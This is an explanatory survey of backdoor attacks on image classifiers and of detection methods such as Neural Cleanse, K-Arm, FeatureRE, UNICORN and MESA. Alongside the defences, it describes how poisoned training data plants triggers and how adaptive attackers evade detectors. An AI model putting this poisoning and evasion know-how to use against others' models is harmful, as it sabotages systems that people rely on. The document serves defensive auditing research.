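# Probing image classifiers with generated inputs to detect backdoors and overfitting

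## Planted triggers, natural shortcuts and overfitting

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a few dozen kinds of road sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and the organisations that use them often download them or pay another firm to train them, which creates an opportunity for sabotage. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule that somebody put into a network on purpose. It changes the network's output when the image contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and leaves other outputs normal.

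An auditor who has the finished network but no trustworthy record of its training can still experiment on it. In generative probing, the auditor creates images by optimisation or with a generative model and studies how the network responds. Interpreting the responses is the hard part, because a network that nobody has tampered with also reacts to strange features of images.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

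A classifier is a function $F_\Theta : \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^M$. It takes an image as a list of $N$ pixel values and returns $M$ numbers, one per class, which users read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest number. $\Theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to reduce a loss. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a set of training images. Nobody specifies which features of an image the network should use, so it can use any that lower the loss, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this.

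Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who sends a network design and some training data to an outside trainer, gets back the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The bottom right corner of these images is always dark, so they used a single bright pixel there as the trigger. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit the corner pixel in each copy, changed the copy's label to a digit of their choice, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. To reach a low loss on this mixture, a network must classify the original images correctly and output the chosen digit when the pixel is lit.

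Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean test images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and for some pairs they were slightly lower. On test images with the lit pixel, which the attacker had not used in training, the networks failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time.

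The same method worked on an object detector for American traffic signs, which locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored system averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the version without the backdoor, and it labelled about 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The system labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

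The customer's accuracy check misses all of this because it measures the wrong quantity. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, distinguish clean accuracy (CA) from the attack success rate (ASR). With a small correction to the second, the definitions are

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[F_\Theta(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[F_\Theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t],$$

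where $x$ is a test image, $y$ its correct label, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ the target class, the label that the attacker wants. The correction is the condition $y \neq t$, which leaves out images that belong to the target class already. Without it, a clean ten-class model that ignores the trigger entirely would seem to have an attack success rate of about 10%. Clean accuracy is an average over images that lack the trigger. No digit in an ordinary MNIST test set has a lit corner, so the customer could test ten thousand more of them and learn nothing about the attack success rate.

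The MNIST attack worked with backdoored images making up 10% of the training data, but attackers soon needed far fewer. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 images to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%. In a clean-label attack, unlike a dirty-label one, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. Other attackers edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the data, as Abbasi and colleagues describe, so a network trained on clean data can still have a backdoor.

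### Networks that go wrong by themselves

A natural shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the class, and the network learns it without anyone planting it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows elsewhere, because grass predicted the label well enough during training.

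An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image optimised to make a network misclassify it, and it works on clean networks as well as backdoored ones. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites the famous example of a panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after an imperceptible change.

Overfitting means fitting the training sample in ways that do not carry over to new data, as when a classifier labels every training photograph of a cat correctly but often mislabels new ones. The gap between training error and test error measures it. Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples, and it can happen even when test accuracy is high. For example, a face classifier may do well on new photographs and still store enough detail about one person's training photograph for someone to extract a likeness.

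Geirhos and colleagues use a toy problem to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, so it had not overfitted. When they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut works on new images from the same source as the training data. It fails only when the data change in a way that removes the pattern it relies on.

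A backdoor need not show up as overfitting. The lit pixel in the BadNets experiment worked on digits the network had never seen. Training and test error are both low on clean images, and both are also low on triggered images when measured against the attacker's labels, so there is no gap between them in either case. A large gap doesn't indicate a backdoor either, since many networks without backdoors overfit.

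Shortcuts resemble backdoors much more closely. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wanted an easy way to study backdoors with real objects as triggers, and realised that public photo collections already show many objects side by side. If someone takes every photograph of a table with a pencil on it, changes the label from "table" to "chair" and trains a network on the result, the pencil becomes a trigger. If whoever photographed the chairs instead happened to leave a pencil in most of the shots, a network might learn much the same rule without anyone having done anything wrong. The two cases differ in how the pencils came to be paired with the labels, which an auditor can't tell from a wrong answer.

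TrojAI was a multi-year programme to find backdoors in trained networks, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural trojans", exploitable weaknesses that networks without planted backdoors had developed by learning shortcuts.

Adversarial perturbations can also look like triggers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes them by whether they can be reused, since an attacker computes a perturbation for one input, while the same trigger works on any input. This is roughly right, but universal perturbations fool a clean network on many different images. Reese and colleagues concede that a patch that strongly changes a network's answers could be either a trojan or an adversarial example. The TrojAI test team tried to widen the difference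 by making its models reasonably robust to adversarial examples, but false positives remained a major issue.

### Triggers and the labels they change

The bright pixel is about the simplest trigger possible. Researchers have since built many other kinds, and an auditor's chance of detecting a backdoor depends heavily on which kind it uses.

- A patch replaces a small region of the image, as the lit pixel and the yellow square do.
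- A blended pattern covers the whole image faintly. Dunnett and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of Hello Kitty mixed into the photograph, with a ratio that controls its transparency.
- A filter changes the colours of the whole image. TrojAI used effects such as a sepia tone and called them "instagram-triggers".
- A warp moves the existing pixels and adds nothing. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift a coarse grid of points by small random amounts, interpolate smoothly between them, and so bend the image very slightly. The attacker draws the grid once and then applies the same bend to every image.
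- A sample-specific trigger is different for every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) gives the formal condition: if $G$ is the attacker's image generator and $x_i \neq x_j$ are two images, then the triggers in $G(x_i)$ and $G(x_j)$ must differ. Dunnett and colleagues describe an attack of this type whose trigger for one image does not work on another.
- A natural object sits in front of the camera when somebody takes the picture. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven of them on face recognition, among them sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

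Early methods for finding triggers looked for a small region that flips the label. This kind of search has a good chance of finding a patch, but a sepia filter changes the whole image, so there is no small region to find. Searching for a single pattern also assumes that the same pattern works across images, which may not be true of a sample-specific trigger.

The attacker also chooses how the trigger changes each label. Nguyen and Tran write a backdoored network as one with $f(x) = y$ on clean images and $f(\mathcal{B}(x)) = c(y)$ on triggered ones, where $\mathcal{B}$ adds the trigger and $c$ maps each true label to the label the attacker wants. Most research deals with all-to-one attacks, in which $c$ is constant and every class goes to the same target. In an all-to-all attack, each class goes to a different wrong class, usually by the rule $c(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$ for $K$ classes numbered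 from 0, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 9 becomes a 0 when there are ten classes. With no single target class, the attack success rate has to count how often the output equals $c(y)$. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) covers attacks between these two types, in which the attacker divides the source classes into groups and gives each group its own target.

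TrojAI often used one-to-one mappings, in which the trigger affects a single source class and sends it to a single target. To get this effect, the test team also put the trigger on training images from other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network could not treat the trigger alone as a sign of the target class. One model could contain up to four such triggers. They are hard to detect because even an auditor who guessed the exact trigger and tried it on a mixed batch from ten equally common classes would see only about a tenth of the labels change, and could easily mistake that for noise.

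### What an auditor has to work with

Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and therefore the gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter each class's probability. Behavioural tests involve feeding in images and observing the outputs, but white-box access also allows other methods.

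| What the auditor has | What it is good for | Does it still test behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Trying any image and reading the label, perhaps with probabilities | Yes |
| Gradients | Steering the search for a trigger instead of guessing | Yes, if the verdict rests on how the network answers the images found |
| Internal activations | Seeing which units respond to a probe | Partly: the input is a probe, but the evidence comes from inside the network |
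| Some clean images | Material on which to try out candidate triggers | Yes |
| Reference models, known to be clean or backdoored | Learning what a normal response looks like | Yes when comparing answers, no when comparing weights |
| Training records | Looking for poisoned images or altered labels | No |

Dunnett and colleagues, who study backdoor removal, assume that the defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean images but no triggered ones. This is plausible for a company that has downloaded a model. TrojAI similarly concentrated on finished models because buyers often have little or no access to the training data. Contestants in its first image-classification round were given 1,000 trained models for developing a detector, but an auditor with one suspicious download will seldom have anything comparable. Some TrojAI teams used such collections to look for statistical oddities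 in the weights without running the network on any images, which can be a good way to audit a model but is not probing.

### Three different claims

Abbasi and colleagues list detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger as separate goals for a defender. An audit report needs finer distinctions, because "we detected a backdoor" can mean three different claims that require very different evidence.

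The most modest claim is that the network has a weakness, meaning that some consistent change to the input causes it to give images from other classes the wrong label. Probing can establish this outright, because the auditor can apply the change to fresh images and count how many the network mislabels.

Showing that the change is the trigger the attacker built in takes more evidence. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, constructed several effective alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data. A high attack success rate therefore does not show that a pattern is the one the attacker used. Nguyen and Tran met a related problem when planting triggers. Networks that they trained on warped images in the standard way tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping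 instead of the warp itself. They had to add images with random warps and correct labels before the networks responded to the intended trigger alone. When a network learns something other than what the attacker meant to plant, it is not obvious which of the two "the trigger" refers to.

Saying that someone planted a weakness is a claim about the network's past. Benchmark experimenters can check a detector's verdicts because they planted the triggers themselves, but an auditor in the field usually doesn't know whether anyone did. Reese and colleagues point out that a network which consistently misclassifies one category may contain a trojan or may simply be badly trained, and the TrojAI teams had to design filters against false alarms of this kind. Training records can help a great deal where they exist. A folder of images of tables with pencils, all relabelled "chair", would be strong evidence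 of planting even if nobody had recovered a working trigger. Without records, the auditor has to argue that such a strong and specific weakness would be very unlikely in a clean network, which requires knowing how clean networks behave.

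## Searching for a trigger pixel by pixel

An auditor without a clean network for comparison can compare the suspect network's classes with one another. If someone planted a trigger for one class, pushing an image into that class should take a much smaller change than pushing it into any other. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure. Most later work on trigger inversion, which reconstructs possible triggers by optimisation, builds on that procedure. Trigger inversion is slow, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds.

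### The search and its penalty

Neural Cleanse represents a candidate trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern $d$ holds colours, and the mask $m$ determines how strongly each of those colours replaces what was in the image:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,d_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ locate a pixel and $c$ is its colour channel. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0, and blends with it at values in between. The lit corner pixel in BadNets corresponds to a mask with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A patch needs only zeros and ones, but fractional values let the auditor improve the mask in small steps by following gradients. The method is white-box because it needs the model's gradients.

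For a suspected target class $t$, the auditor takes a set of clean images and solves

$$\min_{m,d}\; \ell\big(t, F_\Theta(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network gives class $t$ a high probability. The sum is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss the auditor will accept for a smaller mask. If $\lambda$ were zero, the optimiser could paste a whole picture of the target class over every image. If $\lambda$ were very large, the mask would shrink to nothing and the labels would not change. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as $t$.

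The auditor doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the search has to run once for every class. This gives one mask size per class, and the auditor then has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small.

### Which class is the odd one out?

Take an invented network with ten classes, whose masks come out at 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 101, 97 and 20. The median is 98. The distances from the median are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 3, 1 and 78, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class therefore scores

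$$\frac{|20 - 98|}{1.4826 \times 5} = \frac{78}{7.41} \approx 10.5.$$

Neural Cleanse flags any class whose trigger is smaller than the median and whose score is above 2, so this class is far above the threshold. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of medians would reduce its score to a little under 3, because its own extreme value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

If the 88 were 80 and the other values stayed the same, the median would still be 98 and the MAD would still be 5, but the class at 80 would score 18 / 7.41, or about 2.4, and the test would flag it as well, even though no backdoor targets it. The auditor would still be right that this network has a backdoor, but would wrongly name a second target class. If the class at 20 had instead needed an ordinary mask of 98, the class at 80 would score about 3.6 and the auditor would report a backdoor in a clean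 network.

A threshold of 2 can produce false alarms when there are many classes to test. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks small enough to be flagged by chance, and about one in five clean ten-class networks would have at least one flagged class. These figures are only a rough guide, because mask sizes can't go below zero and need not be normally distributed. In a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, one per person, Wang and colleagues flagged the right person and 23 wrong ones, but they flagged none in the clean version. They argue that such false alarms do little harm, because the flagged classes are easier to reach and repairing them barely reduces accuracy. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to repair a network, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a supplier tampered with it.

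The original results were still good. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They had poisoned four using the BadNets method, and the other two came from an earlier attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen units inside the network. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. However, six networks is a small sample, and every trigger was a compact mark covering about 1% to 7% of the image.

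The procedure assumes that the attacker's trigger is small, has the same pattern in every image, makes the classifier predict one particular class, and works on images from all the other classes. Later researchers challenged these assumptions one at a time, usually by building a backdoor that violated one and then a search that didn't require it.

### Backdoors that affect only some classes

When a trigger affects only one source class, the backdoor does little to help a search for a pattern that moves images from every class to the target, and the mask will be about as large as those found for other target classes. Wang and colleagues therefore searched separately for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on a backdoored MNIST network, which has only 90 such pairs.

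The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. On the 1,283-person network, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in all. At the same speed, all 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months. For single classes, Wang and colleagues cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and finishing only the ones with the smallest masks so far. But this can miss the right class, because its mask isn't always among the smallest early on.

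*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a TrojAI network where the true target's mask was still among the larger ones after ten steps, so eliminating the classes with large masks at that point would have eliminated the true target. The paper's method, K-Arm, borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible target class, or each source-target pair, is an arm. K-Arm optimises every arm for two short rounds, then picks one arm to optimise in each later round. In 70% of these later rounds it picks the arm that looks best, judged by how small its mask is and how fast it has been shrinking. In the other 30% it picks an arm at random, so an arm whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still catch up.

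Before the search begins, K-Arm discards classes that look unlikely to be targets. The poisoned training images still looked like stop signs or cats but carried the target label, so the network tends to give the target class a slightly raised score even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a class only if its score is in the top quarter of all class scores for at least 65% of the clean images. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this left 20 candidates.

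The other step is meant to distinguish planted triggers from natural features. Pasting a dog's nose onto photographs of cats may well make a network answer "dog", even if nobody planted a backdoor. Shen and colleagues noticed that when two classes resemble each other, small changes can switch the answer in either direction, while a planted trigger tends to work in only one. So K-Arm also searches for the reverse trigger and favours pairs of classes where the two directions differ sharply. A natural shortcut that works in only one direction, such as grass standing for cows, could still be mistaken for a planted trigger. Ex-Ray, a later method, uses the network's internal features to look for the same distinction.

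On TrojAI networks from rounds two to four, excluding those with filter triggers, the basic bandit search classified about 79% correctly and took half an hour per network. With both additions, it reached 89% in under five minutes. On fourteen ImageNet networks, half of them with a backdoor that worked on all classes, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per network and got 71% right, while K-Arm with its preliminary filter got all fourteen right in under four minutes each. An attacker who knows about the preliminary filter can train the network to keep the target's scores low on clean images. In Shen and colleagues' own test, this cut detection to 40%, although the network's ordinary accuracy also fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a customer might notice.

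### Masks that come out in pieces

The penalty in Neural Cleanse depends only on the mask's total size, so fifty pixels scattered over the image receive the same penalty as fifty pixels in a square. Most physical stickers are in one piece, so a scattered mask is a poor estimate of a patch even if it changes the labels reliably.

TopoTrigger, which a TrojAI team developed, adds a preference for compact shapes through a topological penalty on masks that split into separate pieces. According to Reese and colleagues, it also has a diversity term, which pushes repeated searches towards different answers so that the auditor gets several candidates. A single search can miss triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, one run of Neural Cleanse recovered only one of them.

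### Triggers that are not patches

The simplest way to evade Neural Cleanse is to enlarge the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested white squares of increasing size on a network for German road signs, and once the square passed 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The size needed to evade detection depends on how large the other classes' masks are. In the 1,283-person network, the method still detected squares covering 39% of the image because the ordinary classes needed very large masks. Filters and warps change even more of the image, and no single pair of mask and pattern can describe a warp.

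Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the classifier at its last convolutional layer into a front part $A$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a back part $B$, which turns features into a label. A trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. There should therefore be a small set of features that take nearly the same values in every triggered image, and that settle the label whatever the other features are doing. In six kinds of backdoored network, the team found that triggered images did cluster in this way. If $m$ is now a mask over features and $d$ a list of feature values, the clustered images lie on or near

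$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot d\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The paper calls this a hyperplane.

FeatureRE looks for the hyperplane and for an image transformation that leads to it at the same time. The transformation $G$ is itself a small neural network that takes an image and returns an altered one, so it can imitate a filter or a warp as well as a patch. The search solves

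$$\min_{G,\,m}\; \ell\big(t,\, B((1-m)\odot a + m \odot d)\big),$$

where $a$ holds the features of clean images and $d$ is the average of the features of the altered ones. Three limits keep it honest. The altered images must stay close to the originals, their selected features must vary little from image to image, and the mask may cover at most about 5% of the features. If the result sends more than 80% of cases to the target class, FeatureRE declares a backdoor.

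FeatureRE classified 93% of networks correctly, averaged over six combinations of dataset and attack, using ten clean images per class. The four older inversion methods it was compared with averaged between 58% and 76%. The difference came from the harder triggers. FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 networks with filter triggers and 19 of 20 with triggers that change from image to image. K-Arm detected none of the networks with filter triggers, which were outside its stated scope.

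FeatureRE depends on the trigger's features staying separate from the others, and an attacker can train against that. When Wang and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that mixed the two, FeatureRE's accuracy dropped to 65%, but the network's clean accuracy also dropped, from 94.34% to 87.36%. They take this as a sign that a backdoor must keep its features separate to work well. One adaptive attack is weak evidence for this, since a better one might reduce clean accuracy less.

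A year later four of the same researchers tried a more general formulation. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but apply them in a different coordinate system:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot d\big)$$

The function $\phi$ rewrites the image in new coordinates, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns it back into pixels. This helps because a change that is large in pixels can be small in other coordinates. For example, brightening a photograph slightly changes every pixel, but it changes only one number in coordinates that record the average brightness as one number and the details separately. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse.

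The auditor doesn't know which coordinates the attacker used, so UNICORN learns them. It represents $\phi$ and its inverse with two neural networks and trains both together with the mask and pattern. The search requires that mapping an image to the new space and back return almost the same image, that the mask cover no more than about 10% of that space, and that the stamped image still look like the original. Following FeatureRE, it also requires that the classifier still predict the target class when the auditor combines the suspicious features of a stamped image with the remaining features of another image.

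UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on an average of 95.60% of new images across all the attacks and network designs the team tested. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the team trained 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger and tested them alongside 20 clean ones.

| Method | Patches caught, of 20 | Colour filters caught, of 20 | Warps caught, of 20 | False alarms among 20 clean networks |
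|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TopoTrigger | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

There is strong reason to prefer UNICORN for filters but little reason to prefer it for patches, and it takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Adding the feature-mixing requirement to ordinary Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy on filters only from 52.5% to 55.0%, so most of UNICORN's gain seems to come from searching in other coordinates. The UNICORN team used its own networks and ran the rival methods itself, which usually favors the new method somewhat.

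BTI-DBF, from 2024, begins from the opposite end. Instead of guessing what the trigger does, it first works out which features the network needs for honest classification, and treats the rest as suspect. *BAN* (2024), a paper on a competing detector, gives the step as

$$\min_{m}\; \ell\big(y,\, B(m \odot a)\big) - \ell\big(y,\, B((1-m)\odot a)\big),$$

where $y$ is the image's correct label. The features inside the mask should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the features outside it should be useless for that. BTI-DBF then searches for a change to the image that leaves the useful features alone and moves the others as far as possible. Neither step needs a guess at the target class, so the loop over classes disappears.

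*BAN* points out that the formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. A mask of all ones gets close to the best possible score, because the first loss is then the network's ordinary low loss and the second is the high loss of a network whose features are all zero. But that mask leaves no features on the suspect side for the trigger search to use. *BAN* restricts the mask, and this version found backdoors that the original had missed.

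### More than one target class

The outlier test assumes that most classes are not backdoor targets. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so all the masks may be small. The median is then small too, and no class stands out. Wang and colleagues found that the test became unreliable on the road-sign network once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The searches still recovered the right pattern for each of those classes, and only the comparison between classes failed.

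An auditor can drop the comparison and use a fixed threshold instead. K-Arm flags a TrojAI network as backdoored if its smallest mask has a size below 300, while FeatureRE and UNICORN flag a network if the recovered trigger succeeds often enough. FeatureRE identified nine of ten networks with all-to-all backdoors this way, with one false alarm among ten clean networks. But the threshold is hard to choose. Shen and colleagues tuned K-Arm's on 40 TrojAI networks, half of them known to be clean, and ImageNet needed a different value. Neural Cleanse was attractive because it didn't require the auditor to have such a collection.

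### Patterns that work although nobody planted them

The Neural Cleanse objective rewards any small pattern that moves images to class $t$, whether or not an attacker planted it, and even a clean network has many such patterns. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search can adjust 3,072 colour values and 1,024 mask values, and the pattern often has to work on only a hundred clean images.

The penalty doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations either, because it measures only the mask's total size. A mask of 0.05 at all 1,024 pixels has a total size of about 51, the same as an opaque patch of 51 pixels. It can shift each colour value by up to about 13 steps out of 255, a faint change over the whole picture, as adversarial perturbations usually are. Gradient descent sets each shift in the direction that raises the target's score, so the combined effect of over three thousand shifts can be large. If the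 same shifts work on most images, they form a universal adversarial perturbation.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example in which Neural Cleanse returned such a perturbation, with near-perfect success, for a class that nobody had poisoned. In another case from CIFAR-10, the recovered "trigger" for the class "airplane" resembled an actual aeroplane, so the search had found a legitimate feature of the class. The search can also miss a real patch by settling into a poor solution. *Pick your Poison* sorts the candidates by scoring how differently the network responds to each pattern before and after a repair procedure. This method depends partly on the repair, which has to remove planted rules without disturbing natural ones.

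Restricting the search helps to some extent. In one set of tests, UNICORN's patterns succeeded on 94.25% of new images with the feature-mixing requirement, but only 64.56% without it. UNICORN attributes the drop to the unrestricted search drifting towards general transformations unrelated to the backdoor. Two later methods, SmoothInv and DISTIL, use image-generating models to steer the search away from meaningless noise. However, none of these restrictions tests for the attacker's intentions, so a natural weakness that happens to be compact, stealthy and reliable will satisfy them all.

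Even when a network has a backdoor and the search targets the right class, the pattern it returns may differ from the attacker's. In the four networks that Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves, the recovered patch always appeared in the right place, but on one face-recognition network its size was 171, compared with 576 for the original. They suggest that the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different one works better, and that the penalty removes unneeded pixels. UNICORN adds that a backdoor usually also responds to patterns similar to its trigger.

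The mismatch can be much worse for faint patterns. *REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on two CIFAR-10 backdoors. BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but the pattern it returned for a blended trigger differed significantly from the original. A defence that used this recovered pattern to clean incoming images then left much of the real trigger in place.

Comparing the network's internal responses to the two patterns can expose such a mismatch, but this requires the original trigger, which only an experimenter has. On one network architecture, UNICORN recovered a trigger for an attack that coarsens the image's colours. The recovered trigger succeeded 95.89% of the time, but the features it produced had a cosine similarity of only 0.69 to those of the real trigger (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction).

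Wang and colleagues saw the consequences of this in two networks they obtained from other attackers. In one, the real trigger was a square in the bottom right corner with a size of 3,481. Neural Cleanse returned a pattern less than a tenth as large, in a different part of the image, which activated the relevant internal units about half as strongly. After the team used that pattern to choose 30% of the units to disable, the pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time.

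## Using a generative model to propose triggers

Several research groups have used a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into an image, for part of the search for triggers, instead of setting every pixel separately. The auditor trains the generator, or guides it while it runs, and tests its output on the suspect network.

The benefit to the auditor depends on whether the generator is pretrained. One trained on millions of photographs mostly produces images that look at least a little like photographs, which keeps the search away from meaningless noise. An untrained generator doesn't do this, but the auditor can train it on the suspect network's responses to produce thousands of different working triggers, whereas Neural Cleanse returns one. Generated images can also replace clean images that the auditor doesn't have, although it is sometimes possible to make these substitutes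 without a generator.

### Many triggers instead of one

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and ran a pixel search on the network repeatedly with different random seeds. The recovered patterns varied, but together they formed a continuous region in the space of possible 3-by-3 patterns, and many had a higher attack success rate than the attacker's own trigger. A network trained on one trigger seems to learn to respond to a whole family of them. A single search then returns one member of that family, not necessarily the attacker's trigger.

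Qiao and colleagues tried to recover the whole family. Image generators normally learn from examples, but here there are none, because nobody can tell whether a pattern belongs to the family without trying it on the network. Their method, MESA (short for max-entropy staircase approximator), trains a small generator $G$ directly on the suspect network's answers. The generator turns random noise $z$ into nine coloured pixels. The auditor pastes them at random positions on test images, and $F$ is the probability that the network then gives to the target class. In simplified notation, the generator's loss is

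$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{H}(G),$$

where $\hat{H}$ estimates the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its variety, and $\alpha$ determines how much variety counts. If $\beta$ is 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while triggers that score 0.85 and 0.99 both add nothing. Once its triggers pass the threshold, the generator can reduce the loss further only by producing more varied ones. When Qiao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, the output collapsed onto a small number of patterns. When they set it very high, the patterns became so varied that many of them stopped working.

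Entropy is difficult to measure for outputs with 27 dimensions (nine pixels with three colours each), so MESA instead estimates the mutual information between the noise and the trigger. The two are equivalent here because the noise determines the trigger. MESA also trains a separate generator for each of several values of the threshold $\beta$. Each higher threshold should give a smaller region inside the previous one, and the team found roughly this.

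The main experiment used 51 black-and-white triggers, which cover all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. The generated triggers succeeded more than 94.3% of the time on average for the true target class and less than 5.8% for every other class, so the target class was easy to identify.

To check whether the generated family included the attacker's trigger, the team also retrained each network on correctly labeled images that carried generated triggers, then tested it with the original trigger. The original trigger succeeded 3.4% of the time on average and 5.9% in the worst run. Retraining with a single recovered pattern was much less reliable, and the original trigger still succeeded over 51% of the time in the worst run. Retraining with the attacker's actual trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have, reduced the success rate to 2.4%.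 A single pattern can fail because a network may respond to other patterns too. For example, a network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard's negative and to some patterns in between.

These are good results on an easy version of the problem. MESA must be given the approximate size of the trigger, and Qiao and colleagues also gave it 8,000 test images. A nine-pixel trigger leaves little room for adversarial perturbations, which probably helps explain the wide gap between the target class and the others.

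### Substitutes for clean images

When an auditor has no clean images, *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) makes substitutes through model inversion, which adjusts an image until the suspect network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. It then trains a conditional generator, which takes a class label as well as random noise, so one generator can propose triggers for every class. These triggers can also help repair the network.

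Model inversion does not require an image to look like a member of its class to a person. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) tests whether this matters, using a detector that finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify one image, then applies the same change to other images of the same class. The change usually fails on the other images if the network is clean, but in a backdoored network the search often finds something close to the trigger, which works on most of them. The detector reports a backdoor if, on average, more than half of the other images change class.

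Xiang and colleagues applied this to 40 networks that each distinguished two MNIST digits, half of them backdoored. To make a substitute image, they started from black with a little random noise and raised the probability of the chosen digit above 0.9. Most of the resulting images were atypical of their digit, but the scores of backdoored and clean classes were further apart overall than with real digits. At the fixed threshold, however, the search with substitute images missed one backdoored class and nearly missed another, while the same search with real digits had classified all 40 networks correctly.

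Xiang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the wider separation. Two synthetic images of the same class may have little in common, so in a clean network a change that works on one is even less likely to work on the other. Synthetic images may also be far from anything the network would assign to another class. An ordinary misclassification would then take a large change, making a small planted trigger the smallest change that works. Both explanations are plausible, but MNIST is about the simplest image dataset in use, and Xiang and colleagues left more complicated datasets to future work.

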